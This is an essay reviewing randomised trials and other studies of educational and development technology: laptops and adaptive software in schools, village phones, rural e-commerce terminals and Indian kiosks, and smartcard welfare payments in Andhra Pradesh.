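Peru's teachers had at most a week of training, and perhaps a longer course would have improved the results. *The Use and Misuse of Computers in Education* (Barrera-Osorio and Linden, 2009) reports a trial of a national programme in Colombia that repaired computers donated by companies and installed them in state schools. Teachers in the trial schools had 20 months of training, much of it from a local university, which designed a course on using computers to teach reading and writing in Spanish.

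A lottery in 2006 divided about 100 schools into a programme group and a comparison group. Two years later the programme schools had an average of 13.4 computers and the comparison schools 5.1, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial. Test scores in Spanish and mathematics were about the same in both groups, and only 3 to 4 per cent of pupils in each said they used computers in language class. Teachers used the machines to teach computer skills, which was not the programme's aim. The researchers could find only 63 per cent of the original pupils for the second survey, mainly because many rural families had moved away. Similar shares were missing from both groups, so the missing pupils probably did not hide a gain in scores.

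Colombia's programme focused less on hardware than Peru's, but it still failed to get computers into Spanish lessons. Either the training was not good enough, or the teachers learned what to do but had no reason to change their lessons.

Mo and co-authors tested laptops among the children of migrant workers in Beijing. Cueto and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that such trials have generally found no short-term educational effects. Bando and co-authors compared laptops with textbooks in Honduras, where a lottery decided which primary schools received laptops in place of books. After one school year, pupils in the two groups had learned about the same amount. This shows that the laptops were roughly as good as the books they replaced, not that they were useless, so the choice between them depends on what each costs.

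Studies that did not assign computers by lottery give more mixed results. Romania's government gave poor families vouchers towards a home computer, and Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared families just below the income limit with those just above it. Children in qualifying families got lower school grades but did better on Raven's pattern puzzles. The lower grades suggest that a home computer can displace schoolwork. The better puzzle scores match the hint of a gain in rural Peru, but researchers found no such gain in Lima.

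Cristia and colleagues also describe two small studies of One Laptop per Child. Sharma studied a pilot in 26 schools in Nepal and found no effect in mathematics and a negative effect in language, while Ferrando and co-authors found gains in both subjects in 27 schools in Uruguay. Both studies compared changes over time in schools with and without laptops, so their results depend on the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without the laptops. Because they covered so few schools, they deserve much less weight than the two trials in rural Peru, which each covered hundreds.

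In a longer-term study of Uruguay, Yanguas found that children who had grown up with the laptops were no more likely to enrol in or finish secondary school, or to go on to university or college. In Argentina, however, Yanguas found that more access to computers and the internet made secondary students more likely to move up a grade and to graduate. This is the clearest favourable result on schooling, but access was not assigned by lottery.

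### What the tests may have missed

Supporters of One Laptop per Child can reasonably object that its aim was never higher test scores. The foundation behind it promised "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning" and a connection to the wider world, which exams in mathematics and reading do not measure. The trials also measured some of these outcomes.

The laptops improved children's digital skills. In Lima, children with laptops and internet scored about 1 SD higher than those without on a test of using the XO laptop, 0.21 SD higher on a test using an ordinary Windows computer, and 0.33 SD higher on internet skills. These gains closed the gap with children who already had a computer at home. In rural Peru, the gains were mostly limited to using the XO, which the children were unlikely to use later at work.

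Cheaper programmes may produce the same skills. Malamud and colleagues cite a study by Bet and co-authors, who found sizeable gains in digital skills in Peru from fairly small increases in shared computers at school. A $200 laptop cost nearly half of the roughly $438 that Peru spent on each primary pupil in 2008. In low-income countries, where governments spent about $48 a year on each primary pupil, it would have cost as much as four years of schooling.

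The trials also found no gain in motivation. Cristia and colleagues saw no sign that the rural pupils were keener on school. In an earlier report on the Lima trial, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) found that teachers thought children with laptops made less effort than the others. By the end of 2012 this difference was no longer significant, and the laptops and internet had not changed the children's self-esteem overall or how sociable their teachers thought they were.

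Neither the rural studies nor the Lima trial tested creativity. The closest measure was perhaps the word-listing test. Pupils in the 2013 rural survey did 0.19 SD better on it, but this gain was also no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Creativity is hard to test, and laptops may have encouraged it in ways that nobody recorded.

The effect on later careers is also mostly unknown. The rural follow-up ended in 2019, when its oldest pupils were just finishing secondary school. Only 6 per cent of comparison pupils enrolled in university on time, too few to show whether laptops changed what pupils studied. In Uruguay, Yanguas found some evidence that students moved away from science and technology towards social sciences, the opposite of what a programme to prepare children for a digital economy would be meant to achieve. None of these studies measured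 earnings. Laptops could still have raised them, but would have had to do so without improving school results or adding years of education.

### Which explanation the results fit

In rural Peru, computers per pupil increased almost tenfold, but test scores did not rise. The ten-year study was large enough to detect even a modest gain. A shortage of laptops was therefore not what held back learning in these schools.

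The skills explanation predicts people will use the devices but results will barely change. This fits the homes in Lima and the first 15 months in the rural schools, where children used the laptops a great deal, mostly with nobody to show them how to learn from them. The institutions explanation predicts devices will sit idle, which also fits part of the evidence. Head teachers kept laptops at school because nobody would replace a lost one, and lessons hardly changed.

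The trials cannot distinguish between the two classroom explanations. Teachers in Colombia had 20 months of training and their language lessons barely changed, which is some evidence that the problem was not simply a lack of training. But they still had to work out for themselves how to fit computers into an ordinary lesson.

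## Trials that paired devices with a teaching method

Researchers have also tested programmes whose designers decide in advance what the device is for. Peru and Colombia left that choice mostly to pupils and teachers. Some of the tested programmes use software that chooses each pupil's next exercise, while others add tablets to a reading course or supply phones that open a single website. The skills explanation predicts large gains from such programmes, and the institutions explanation predicts gains that fade once ordinary staff take over.

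### Software that adjusts to each pupil

Mindspark, which the Indian firm Educational Initiatives developed over more than a decade, starts with a test. The questions get harder or easier until the pupil gets some right and some wrong, which shows roughly what level they have reached. The software then sets exercises at that level and adjusts its estimate as the pupil answers. A 13-year-old who is four years behind in mathematics gets work meant for nine-year-olds, whatever the class textbook covers. The software also sorts wrong answers by type, because a pupil who thinks 0.15 is larger than 0.3 needs a different explanation from one who misread the question. Unlike an AI tutor, Mindspark selects from material that people have already written, including more than 45,000 questions.

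In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested software in Delhi that adjusted lessons to each pupil's level, which few teachers there could have done. The average sixth-grader in the study was about 2.5 grades behind the curriculum in mathematics, and the average ninth-grader was 4.5 grades behind. Pupils in the same grade typically spanned five or six grade levels.

The 619 pupils in the trial had volunteered from five state schools. A lottery gave 314 of them vouchers to attend after-school centres in poor neighbourhoods for free. The centres offered 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session on the software and half in a group of about 15 with an instructor, who mostly supervised homework. After 4.5 months, pupils with vouchers scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those without. The tests were on paper,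 so being used to computers gave pupils no advantage.

These are intention-to-treat effects, and the average winner attended only 58 per cent of the sessions. The researchers estimated that 90 days of attendance would raise scores by 0.6 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

Weak and strong pupils gained about equally, contrary to Toyama's theory of technology as an amplifier. Relative to what they would have learned without a voucher, weak pupils gained far more than strong ones, because the weakest third of the pupils without vouchers made no measurable progress during the trial. But all the pupils in the trial had volunteered, and they had scored about 0.15 SD higher than their schoolmates in earlier exams. The trial therefore cannot show how well the software works for pupils who do not want to take part.

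The gains also depended on the test. In the schools' own exams, voucher winners scored 0.19 SD higher in Hindi but no higher in mathematics. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that most of the mathematics Mindspark set was below the grade level of the exams.

### Extra teaching time

Voucher winners could get up to nine more hours of instruction a week, and the extra time alone might explain their gains. Berry and Mukherjee, cited by Muralidharan and colleagues, tested a tutoring programme in Delhi in the same period. Pratham, an Indian education charity, taught middle-school pupils the curriculum for their grade in groups of up to 20, for two hours a day, six days a week, without technology. After a year the pupils had learned no more than the comparison group, so more hours of ordinary teaching were evidently not enough.

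The comparison is between two separate programmes, though, and does not show that the software would work by itself. Instructors at the Mindspark centres encouraged pupils to attend and kept them working at the screen, so the 0.37 SD is the effect of the software and a supervising adult together.

Linden's *Complement or Substitute?* reports two trials in Gujarat of software that reinforced what pupils had covered in class. According to J-PAL, the trials covered 2,156 pupils in 60 schools run by the organisation Gyan Shala in Ahmedabad. Pupils who used the software after school, in addition to their lessons, benefited. Pupils who used it during school, in place of teaching, learned 0.57 SD less than they otherwise would have, a loss larger than the gain in Delhi. A programme with useful software can therefore still do harm if it displaces good teaching.

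A trial in 157 Brazilian primary schools tested replacing one ordinary mathematics lesson a week with a Khan Academy session in the computer lab. *Are Public Schools Ready to Integrate Math Classes with Khan Academy?* (Ferman, Finamor and Lima, 2019) found that pupils liked mathematics more but were on average no better at it.

*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) provides the best evidence that learning software can help when it replaces lessons, although these results suggest that it helps only as an extra. The paper tested Mindspark in 80 government schools in Rajasthan. Half of the schools, chosen by lottery, got a computer lab, which about 6,500 pupils a year in grades one to eight used. Each class had three lab periods a week in mathematics and three in Hindi, in place of ordinary lessons. When there were too few computers, two pupils shared one.

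After 18 months, pupils in the lab schools were ahead of comparison pupils by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. Comparison pupils had gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period, so the software increased gains by roughly half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi. Muralidharan and Singh place these effects at around the 90th percentile of those in large education trials in poor countries.

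In the middle grades of lab schools, some lab periods replaced other subjects, so pupils had about 25 per cent more time for mathematics and Hindi. That was too little to account for the results, because pupils in those grades learned twice as much mathematics as the comparison group. The effects were also nearly the same when the researchers looked only at classes whose total time matched that of a paired comparison school. This check is weaker than the lottery because head teachers set the timetables themselves.

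It is less certain why software could replace lessons in Rajasthan but not in Gujarat. The Gujarat software repeated the class's material, while Mindspark taught each pupil at their own level, which the teacher could not do. The quality of the lessons that the software replaced may matter as much. A lesson pitched four grades above a pupil is easy to improve on, but the lessons in the Gujarat schools may have been much better than that.

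### One website instead of the open internet

In Lima, children with home internet spent more of their time on entertainment and social sites than on learning sites. In a Malawi trial described in *Restricted Access* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza, 2022), pupils borrowed smartphones that could open only Wikipedia. The trial took place in government boarding schools that had no internet and banned mobile phones. According to the news report *Restricted internet access could be key to academic gains* (2022), a lottery picked 300 of the 1,500 pupils in four schools to borrow the phones from a "digital library" after school and at weekends for a school year.

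English exam scores rose by 0.10 SD on average and by 0.20 SD among low achievers, whose biology scores also rose by 0.14 SD. The programme was closer to hardware alone than Mindspark was, because no teacher set exercises and no software tracked progress. Unlike the laptop programmes, it gave interesting reading material to pupils who could already read some English and had little else to read.

The trial compared Wikipedia with no internet, and it shows that supervised, limited access can raise scores. No group had the open internet under the same supervision, so the trial cannot show that the limit was the reason.

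*Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom, 2026), a follow-up study of the same pupils, found that nearly all of them kept critical misconceptions about pregnancy and HIV risk, even though they used Wikipedia intensively and were prompted to search for correct information. Reading more improved their English but did not correct beliefs they had no particular reason to question.

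### What a unit of learning costs

To compare programmes that differ in cost, economists divide each programme's cost per pupil by its effect on test scores. Piper, Zuilkowski and colleagues (2016) did this in *Does technology improve reading outcomes?* for three versions of a reading and mathematics programme in Kenya. One gave tablets to the supervisors who support teachers, another gave tablets to the teachers, and the third gave e-readers to the pupils.

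All three versions raised English and Kiswahili scores above those of comparison pupils, and their effects did not differ significantly. The gains came with the teaching programme, and putting more devices in classrooms added little. When effects are similar, the cheapest version gives the most learning per dollar. A supervisor's tablet serves every class the supervisor visits, while an e-reader serves one child at a time. Piper and colleagues concluded that cost should be the main consideration in choosing school technology.

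The two Mindspark trials allow a similar comparison between two ways of delivering the same software. The costs below are for a full year, but the gains were measured after four to five months, so the cost per 0.1 SD is useful for comparing the two columns rather than as a price.

| | Delhi after-school centres | Rajasthan government schools |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost per pupil | $180 | $41 |
| Gain in mathematics | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
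| Gain in Hindi | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Cost per 0.1 SD in mathematics | $49 | $27 |
| Cost per 0.1 SD in Hindi | $78 | $37 |

Rajasthan's schools got about half the effect for less than a quarter of the cost. They paid no rent, used the labs throughout the school day and often put two pupils at one computer. Their annual cost of $41 per child includes laptops and lab repairs, spread over five years. Spread the same way, a $200 XO laptop costs $40 a year, so Peru spent about as much per child on machines alone and got no measurable gain in mathematics or reading.

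The software is much cheaper to add where schools already have working computers. Muralidharan and Singh put its cost in the third year at about $11 per pupil, excluding hardware. But Rajasthan spends about $565 a year on each pupil in government schools. A low-income country that spends $48 per pupil could not afford another $41, and it would often have to buy solar panels too.

The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel (GEEAP), a group of researchers and officials convened by the World Bank, UNICEF and the British and American aid agencies, ranks education programmes by cost-effectiveness. Its *2023 Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* lists "investing in hardware like laptops, tablets and computers alone" among the "Bad Buys". The panel put adaptive software for schools that already have the hardware in a middle category, promising but with limited evidence. Two approaches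 that need no computers ranked higher: grouping pupils by what they know instead of by age, and giving teachers detailed lesson plans with continuing support. This was still the latest ranking on GEEAP's website in July 2026. Muralidharan and Piper both sit on the panel, so its verdict is not fully independent of the trials above.

Textbooks, extra teachers, school buildings and higher salaries are also "Bad Buys" when governments pay for them alone and leave other problems in place, so laptops are not unusual in failing this way. In a later review of the evidence, *Education Technology*, Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) likewise advised governments to avoid hardware-first programmes, and found that results depend on what the technology replaces and whether adults supervise its use.

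### When ordinary schools take over

The Delhi centres closed soon after the trial ended. Parents were unwilling to pay even the subsidised fee of $3 a month, and the donors stopped funding centres that could not fill their places. Parents may have been short of money, or may not have been able to see the gains because they barely showed up in school mathematics exams.

Copying a successful programme can even do harm. Muralidharan and Singh cite Kerwin and Thornton, who found that a cheaper version of a highly effective literacy programme had sharply negative effects. The Rajasthan trial is reassuring on this point, because it took place in ordinary government schools and included every pupil in a class. But Educational Initiatives had picked schools with the infrastructure for a lab, and outsiders covered the salary of an assistant in each school, about $150 a month. The assistants looked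 after the computers and helped pupils log in, but did no teaching.

In the third year, the programme saved money by having each assistant cover three or four schools. Pupils' use of Mindspark fell to about half its earlier level. The implementers saw this in the software's records and worked with schools to fix it. Use recovered within a few months, but the year's total was still about 15 per cent lower. The programme's estimated yearly contribution to learning fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi. These estimates do not come from a new lottery and are too imprecise to prove a decline. The gain for each hour on the software did not fall, so the most likely cause of any decline is that pupils spent fewer hours on it.

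The assistant thus seems to have mattered a good deal, despite doing no teaching. Teachers were supposed to accompany their classes, but researchers visiting the labs found them present only about half of the time. This supports the institutions explanation. The software supplied the teaching skill, but somebody still had to make sure that the lab was open and pupils were working. Beg and co-authors similarly found that a programme of video lessons in Pakistan raised learning when it trained and involved teachers, and lowered it when it did not.

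Exams are another institutional obstacle. Pupils in the lab schools did no better than others in the official exams. In mathematics, more than 97 per cent of the questions Mindspark gave eighth-graders were below their grade level. Nearly all teachers told the researchers the software was useful, but mainly for understanding rather than exam results. A head teacher whose school is judged on exams therefore has a reason to return the lab periods to textbook lessons. Poor teaching did limit these schools, but part of the cause was a curriculum that most pupils could not follow, and training teachers to deliver it better would not have solved that.

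Other governments have gone further without a charity running the labs. EducationWorld, an Indian magazine, reports that Michael Kremer and colleagues tested adaptive software with 14,000 pupils in 120 government schools in Andhra Pradesh between 2023 and 2025. Pupils who used it made about 2.3 times the gains of those who did not. The state had introduced the software in 2019, and more than 1,200 schools now use it. A ratio like this can look large partly because the comparison pupils learned so little, but it is evidence that gains can survive in a programme a state government adopted for itself.

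Malawi is attempting the hardest version of this approach, in a low-income country where more than 80 per cent of pupils cannot read a single familiar word at the end of fourth grade. Its national programme gives schools solar power, teacher training and shared tablets with adaptive reading and mathematics software. The programme reaches more than 680,000 pupils in over 1,000 primary schools, each using a tablet for at least 30 minutes a day, according to *Tablets transform early learning* in the Malawian newspaper The Nation. Imagine Worldwide (2024), which runs the programme with the government, puts the cost below $7 per child a year.

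So far, most of the evidence comes from Imagine Worldwide itself. In the programme's first year, its researchers sampled 60 of 500 schools and found consistently positive results, though not all were statistically significant. In an earlier randomised trial, children who had used the tablets for 13 months were 4.2 months ahead in literacy. An outside evaluator, Guthrie Gray-Lobe of the University of Chicago, is now testing the programme on a larger scale with colleagues. Their trial, registered as *Last Mile Education Technology* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), assigned 125 schools to the tablets and 221 to a comparison group, with the first follow-up tests planned for June 2026.

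That trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.12 SD, so it could miss an effect as large as the 0.10 SD median for education trials. It is most useful for its length, because Gray-Lobe and colleagues plan to test new pupils after Imagine Worldwide hands the programme over to the government, which will show whether the gains continue under government management.

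## Telecentres, village kiosks and shared terminals

Randomised evidence on telecentres is scarce. Schools suit trials because researchers can assign them at random, and pupils attend every day and can all sit the same test. Telecentres are harder to study because anyone can walk in for any purpose, and their operators usually have a stronger need to attract customers than to maintain a comparison group. *Connecting people for development* (Sey, Coward and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 2009 review that found "limited conclusive evidence" of what shared computers do for people beyond giving them access.

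### A lottery that broke down in Rwanda

A village phone is a telecentre with only one handset. From 2006 the Grameen Foundation, a charity that supports small-scale lending, and the mobile operator MTN Rwanda offered villagers a Nokia phone that ran off a car battery and, with a roof antenna, worked up to about 30 kilometres from a mast. The owner charged neighbours for calls and bought the phone with a six-month loan, repaid at $43.50 a month.

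Futch and McIntosh (2009), in *Tracking the Introduction of the Village Phone Product in Rwanda*, planned to decide by lottery which communities got phones first. When they returned 15 months after their first survey, 94 of 378 communities had a village phone, but the lottery had little effect on which ones did. Phones had reached 29 per cent of the communities that were due to get them and 22 per cent of those that were supposed to wait.

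Ordinary business problems had undone the plan. More borrowers were defaulting as new, unregulated lenders entered the market, and the programme's lenders refused to finance phones for groups behind on repayments. Some people who had wanted to run a phone in 2006 had changed their minds. The researchers had also pressed the lenders to find enough candidates, some of whom may have been unsuitable. As a result, fewer phones than expected went to the chosen communities, and staff under pressure to place them gave some to the comparison group.

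The usual correction, dividing the estimated effect by the difference in use, would not have helped. That difference was only 7 percentage points, so dividing by it would have multiplied any random error by about 14, and even the 7 points could have been due to chance. Futch and McIntosh stopped relying on the lottery and compared how communities with and without phones had changed.

The share of communities where people could make a call locally rose from 51 to about 90 per cent among those that got a village phone and from 64 to 81 per cent among the others, so the phones seem to account for about 22 points of the increase. Farmers in the phone communities became more likely to arrange their own transport to market, but they did not get better prices. A possible reason is that farmers often depended on established buyers for credit and so could not use what they learned by phone to sell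 elsewhere, as Molony found in Tanzania.

The operators did not do well either. MTN's call records show that the average phone earned $30.50 a month, about 70 per cent of the loan payment, because customers used it for only four and a quarter hours a month. Household profits did not rise, but that estimate comes from 49 households that got a phone and has a margin of error of about $50 a month either way. The call records are better evidence because they do not depend on memory.

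The communities and operators that got phones were probably doing better to begin with. The operators had about twice the revenue of the other candidates before the phones arrived. This would tend to make the phones look more useful than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of gains. But the study cannot show what a first telephone does for a village, because MTN already had a similar public phone on the market. Even after the village phones arrived, the MTN phone was still the nearest one in more than 60 per cent of the communities that received them.

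### Online shopping terminals in rural China

The strongest trial of a shared terminal comes from China, where villagers used it to shop. By 2018 the shopping platform Taobao had named more than 3,000 rural places with high online sales "Taobao Villages". The government hoped to spread this success, and between 2014 and 2018 a national programme connected more than 40,000 villages to online trade.

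The programme supplied more than a computer. A large e-commerce firm built warehouses near each county's main town, paid the full cost of carrying parcels between the town and the villages, put a terminal in the middle of each village, and employed a manager to help people buy and sell. Villagers could pay in cash when their goods arrived, so they did not need an online account or have to trust a seller they had never met.

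In *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2018), Couture, Faber and colleagues persuaded the firm to add five villages to its list in each of eight counties, then randomly assigned 60 villages to get the programme and 40 to wait. The firm opened terminals in only 38 of the 60, mainly because some of the managers it chose turned the job down, and in 5 of the 40 that were meant to wait. The share of villages with a terminal still differed by about 51 percentage points between the groups, enough for the random assignment to remain useful for measuring the programme's effects.

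A year later, households in villages assigned a terminal by lottery were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have bought something through the programme than those in comparison villages. Adjusting for villages that did not follow the lottery puts the effect of having a terminal at about 9 points. Counting people in comparison villages who had used a terminal in a nearby village brings the share of households using the service to about 14 or 15 per cent.

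Couture and colleagues worked out the benefit to shoppers from how much spending they moved to the terminal. People who shift a large share of their spending to a new shop must be getting better prices, goods or convenience there. The size of the gain also depends on how readily people switch between shops, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a single type of goods:

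new cost of living ÷ old cost of living = (share of spending that stays with other shops)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Households that used the terminal spent about 14 per cent of their retail budget there, so the share they spent elsewhere was 0.86. With σ at 3.87, a value from research on Mexican households with similar incomes, the result is 0.95, a fall of about 5 per cent. The researchers did the calculation separately for durable goods, such as televisions and washing machines, and for everything else. The table gives their estimates for the surveyed households in villages that had no parcel service before.

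| Fall in the retail cost of living | All households | Households that used the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 3.4% | 19.9% |
| Other goods | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| All retail goods | 0.8% | 5.6% |

Weighting the sample to represent everyone in the villages lowers the gains in the bottom row to 0.7 per cent for the average household and 4.7 per cent for users. Retail goods made up 55 per cent of household spending, so the average household gained about 0.4 per cent of its total budget. The figures also depend on σ, which the trial did not measure. Raising σ by one reduces the gain for users to 4.1 per cent, and lowering it by one increases the gain to 8.7 per cent. The 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of what the service was worth to its users, not an observed fall in village shop prices.

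Incomes did not rise. Monthly income per person was 8 yuan lower in the villages due to get a terminal, on an average of 916 yuan, and the margin of error was about 140 yuan. The survey alone could therefore have missed a gain of almost 15 per cent. It could also have missed a rare success, such as one family with a thriving online business. The firm's records, which cover about 12,000 villages for up to 28 months after a terminal opened, make either possibility unlikely. Villages with a terminal for more than two years sent out about 10 parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in all. Couture and colleagues assumed that these parcels were worth as much per kilogram as China's exports and counted their whole value as local income. Even then, the parcels added at most 0.17 per cent to income per person.

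The Taobao Villages succeeded, but they were a poor guide to how a typical village would do, even among those the firm had picked as promising.

### Delivery and help with ordering

The programme tackled two obstacles at once, since most villages had no parcel service and many villagers had never shopped online. In the roughly 15 per cent of villages that already had commercial parcel delivery, it added only a terminal and a manager to help with ordering, and this brought in almost no new customers. In villages without a parcel service, the terminal raised the share of households using the programme by 10.6 points. This suggests that unfamiliarity with online shopping was not the main obstacle. Households with more schooling were also no more likely to use the programme.

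More than half of the households owned a smartphone and nearly 40 per cent had someone who had used the internet, yet online purchases made up less than 1 per cent of their spending. The binding constraint was parcel delivery, which is hard to reconcile with the view that skills alone hold people back. Delivery, like a clinic's supply of drugs, is a physical complement to the technology, and neither training nor bandwidth can replace it.

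The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall effects, because the lottery did not decide which villages had a parcel service. The comparison rests on about 15 villages, which may have differed in other ways. When the researchers controlled for remoteness, age, schooling, income and distance to the terminal together, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The trial suggests that a manager's help was not enough by itself, but because every village with subsidised delivery also had a manager, it cannot show whether delivery alone would have been enough.

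The distribution of gains is closer to Toyama's view that technology favours the better-off. Younger and richer households used the terminals more. The estimated saving was about 1.5 per cent for a household whose main earner was 25 and close to zero where the main earner was over 60. Couture and colleagues had no access to the programme's costs, so they could not say whether the savings justified the subsidy.

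### Kiosks in Indian villages

Most telecentres had neither a paid manager nor a delivery service. India set up more telecentres than any other country, and *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (Kuriyan and Toyama, 2007) brings together three years of fieldwork there, with some in Ghana and Kenya. The researchers surveyed 300 kiosks and 1,000 customers and non-customers, interviewed 100 operators in depth, and recorded how people used the computers in 13 kiosks.

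The few kinds of kiosk that lasted mainly taught basic computing, worked as ordinary internet cafés, edited wedding photographs, or handled government business such as certificates and electricity bills. The government kiosks did far better if officials closed the other ways of getting the same service, a decision that has little to do with computers. Otherwise too few customers came. In one survey of 50 kiosk owners in Andhra Pradesh, those in larger centres made an average profit of about 8,450 rupees a month, while the more rural ones lost money on average.

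Governments and charities hoped that villagers would use the kiosks for advice on farming and health. At some kiosks that offered a range of services, farming, health and government services together made up less than 10 per cent of use. Customers preferred photography, printing and games. Kuriyan and Toyama point out that demand for advice and government services was higher where operators offered and advertised them consistently, so poor supply partly explained the low use. A kiosk could put a patient in touch with a doctor, but the patient still needed drugs, money and transport to a hospital.

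Kiosks run as businesses served mostly better-off, educated young men. Many women were under pressure to stay at home or go out only with a male relative, and a kiosk was often an enclosed room run by a man. Charities that set out to reach women or poorer families did reach them, but only with subsidies and constant supervision. One exception was Budikote, a village in Karnataka, where the children of farm labourers earning 40 to 50 rupees a day took computer courses that cost up to 1,500 rupees for three months. They walked in from more remote villages, and some students said people at the training centre in the nearest town mocked them.

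These studies describe kiosks well but cannot measure their effects, because the researchers had no comparison villages and, as they acknowledge, did not choose the kiosks at random. A kiosk that failed may still have helped its village, since it could have taught many people to type before closing for lack of income. Toyama later used telecentres as the main example in the paper on technology as an amplifier, so this fieldwork is not an independent test of that idea.

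### Learning to use a computer in public

*Connecting people for development* reports more favourable results from a five-year project on libraries, telecentres and internet cafés in eight countries, from Bangladesh to Chile. Sey and colleagues surveyed users and non-users, including some former users. Among former users, 28 per cent had first used a computer in a public place and 35 per cent had first gone online in one. About 75 per cent of former users stopped going after they got a computer and internet connection of their own.

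Half of current users said these places were the most important for learning to use the internet, and 40 per cent said the same about learning to use computers. Nearly half of users in Bangladesh asked staff for help on most or all visits. Libraries and telecentres were six times as likely as internet cafés to offer training. Users of shared computers may therefore have been taught some of the skills that children given laptops in Peru had to learn on their own.

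More than half of users also reported benefits to their education and their access to help with finding work, and between 25 and 40 per cent reported a benefit to their income. These answers are weak evidence of an effect. The surveys were taken at one point in time, and people who found a place useless mostly had no reason to keep going there. Some first-time users would have learned elsewhere a year or two later. Sey and colleagues themselves say that shared computers contribute to what people achieve but cannot be shown to cause it.

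Their users, like those in India, were mostly young, male, urban and of middling income and education, and spent most of their time on messages and entertainment. Sey and colleagues regard this as less of a failure, arguing that games and social networks teach skills people later use at work. They add that few people look for a job or health advice every week, so a service can matter a great deal even if it makes up a small share of visits. This is a fair objection to judging kiosks by each service's share of use, as the Indian studies did, but it does not show that the rare visits for jobs or health advice were useful.

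### Kiosks that helped to sell soybeans

In October 2000, ITC, a large Indian conglomerate, began setting up internet kiosks and warehouses in the state of Madhya Pradesh so that it could buy soybeans directly from farmers. At the kiosks, called e-Choupals, farmers could look up wholesale prices and then choose whether to sell to ITC or in the traditional market. *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India* (Goyal, 2010) used records from the state's markets and found that soybean prices rose significantly after the kiosks arrived. Farmers also planted more land with soybeans, which suggests that they expected the better prices to last.

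ITC's kiosks did not need to find paying customers, because the company could treat them as a cost of buying soybeans. In other projects, many villagers would not spend 10 rupees to look something up when a neighbour might know the answer. ITC also chose its operators based on their education, family and standing in the village, and presented them at a public ceremony to put some social pressure on them to do the job well.

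Kuriyan and Toyama doubt that the computers did much to raise prices. They credit the warehouses, where ITC weighed the crop with modern equipment and paid on the spot, and put the contribution of computing at "next to zero". This is consistent with Goyal's result, because the kiosks and warehouses belonged to one programme and Goyal measured their combined effect. Evidence from Rwanda gives their view some support, since better access to phones there, without a new buyer, did not raise farmers' prices. But phone access differs from a posted price, and settling the question would require comparing areas with kiosks alone, warehouses alone and both. ITC also chose where to expand, so other changes in those places could explain some of the price rise.

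Even a kiosk with one valuable use may not need a computer. In the Warana district of Maharashtra, a project costing about $500,000 put computers in 53 villages to give sugarcane farmers prices and expert advice. The farmers ignored both, and their cooperative instead used the computers to tell them about their harvested cane. When repair bills grew, Toyama's team replaced the computers in seven villages with mobile phones that sent and received the same information by text message. After six months, the phones had proved cheaper and quicker, users preferred them, and the other villages were asking to switch.

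## Randomised trials of e-government

E-government is easier to test than telecentres. A kiosk has to attract customers, but people who depend on a government payment have to use whatever system the government chooses, so a state can move some districts to a new system before others and compare them. Indian states have done this several times, mostly with the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promises every rural household 100 days a year of paid manual work. Leakage from the scheme is unusually easy to measure, because the government records what it pays out and researchers can ask workers what they received.

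If a worker earns 100 rupees, the official who runs the worksite might report 150 rupees' worth of work and hand over 90, keeping 50 by over-reporting and 10 by underpaying.

leakage rate = (money paid out − money received) ÷ money paid out

The rate here is 60 ÷ 150, or 40 per cent. Officials can also claim wages for "ghosts", who do not exist, or for real villagers who did no work and never hear about the claim.

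### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Under the old system in the state of Andhra Pradesh, wages went from the state to the district, the subdistrict and then workers' post office accounts. Workers who could not read often gave their passbooks to the worksite official, who withdrew the cash for all of them and shared it out.

From 2006 the state began to pay workers through banks and identify them with smartcards. The banks' contractors recruited a local woman in each village as the agent who paid out the cash. The smartcards stored the owner's fingerprints and account details. To collect wages, a worker put the card into a handheld device and scanned the finger the device specified. If the scan matched the card, the agent paid the worker and the device printed a receipt.

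Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested smartcard payments in 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. A lottery chose 112 subdistricts to get the system first, while the other 45 waited more than two years. The state also moved pensions for elderly, widowed and disabled people to the system. After two years, only about half of payments in the smartcard areas went to people with cards, so the effects below, which cover the work scheme, are those of a half-finished programme.

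| | Comparison areas | Effect of the smartcard programme |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Wait between doing the work and getting the money | 34 days | 6 to 10 days less |
| Household's weekly earnings from the scheme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Households that worked on the scheme | 42% | 7 points more |
| Leakage rate | 30.7% | 12.7 points less |

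Government spending on the scheme did not change, so the workers' extra money came from a fall in leakage. Most of this money had previously been claimed in the names of real villagers who received neither work nor pay. Officials could no longer collect these wages once the villager had a card, and a cap on budgets stopped them from making up the loss with new claims. They seem to have responded by giving people real work to match the wages they were claiming. Claims for ghost workers hardly declined, because the state went on paying people without cards.

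The evidence that earnings rose is stronger than the evidence that the leakage rate fell. Households with a job card had 1.9 cards on average, but the official records covered only the one card in the sample, so the researchers had to adjust for wages paid on the others. A fall in leakage as large as the one they estimated would arise by chance about 11 times in 100 if the programme had no effect. On surprise visits to worksites, researchers counted 39 per cent more people at work in the smartcard areas, which supports the workers' accounts, although this estimate is also imprecise.

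Pensions improved less because they had less room for improvement. The state pays a fixed sum each month to a mostly fixed list of people, and leakage was only about 6 per cent before the change. Leakage fell by 2.8 percentage points.

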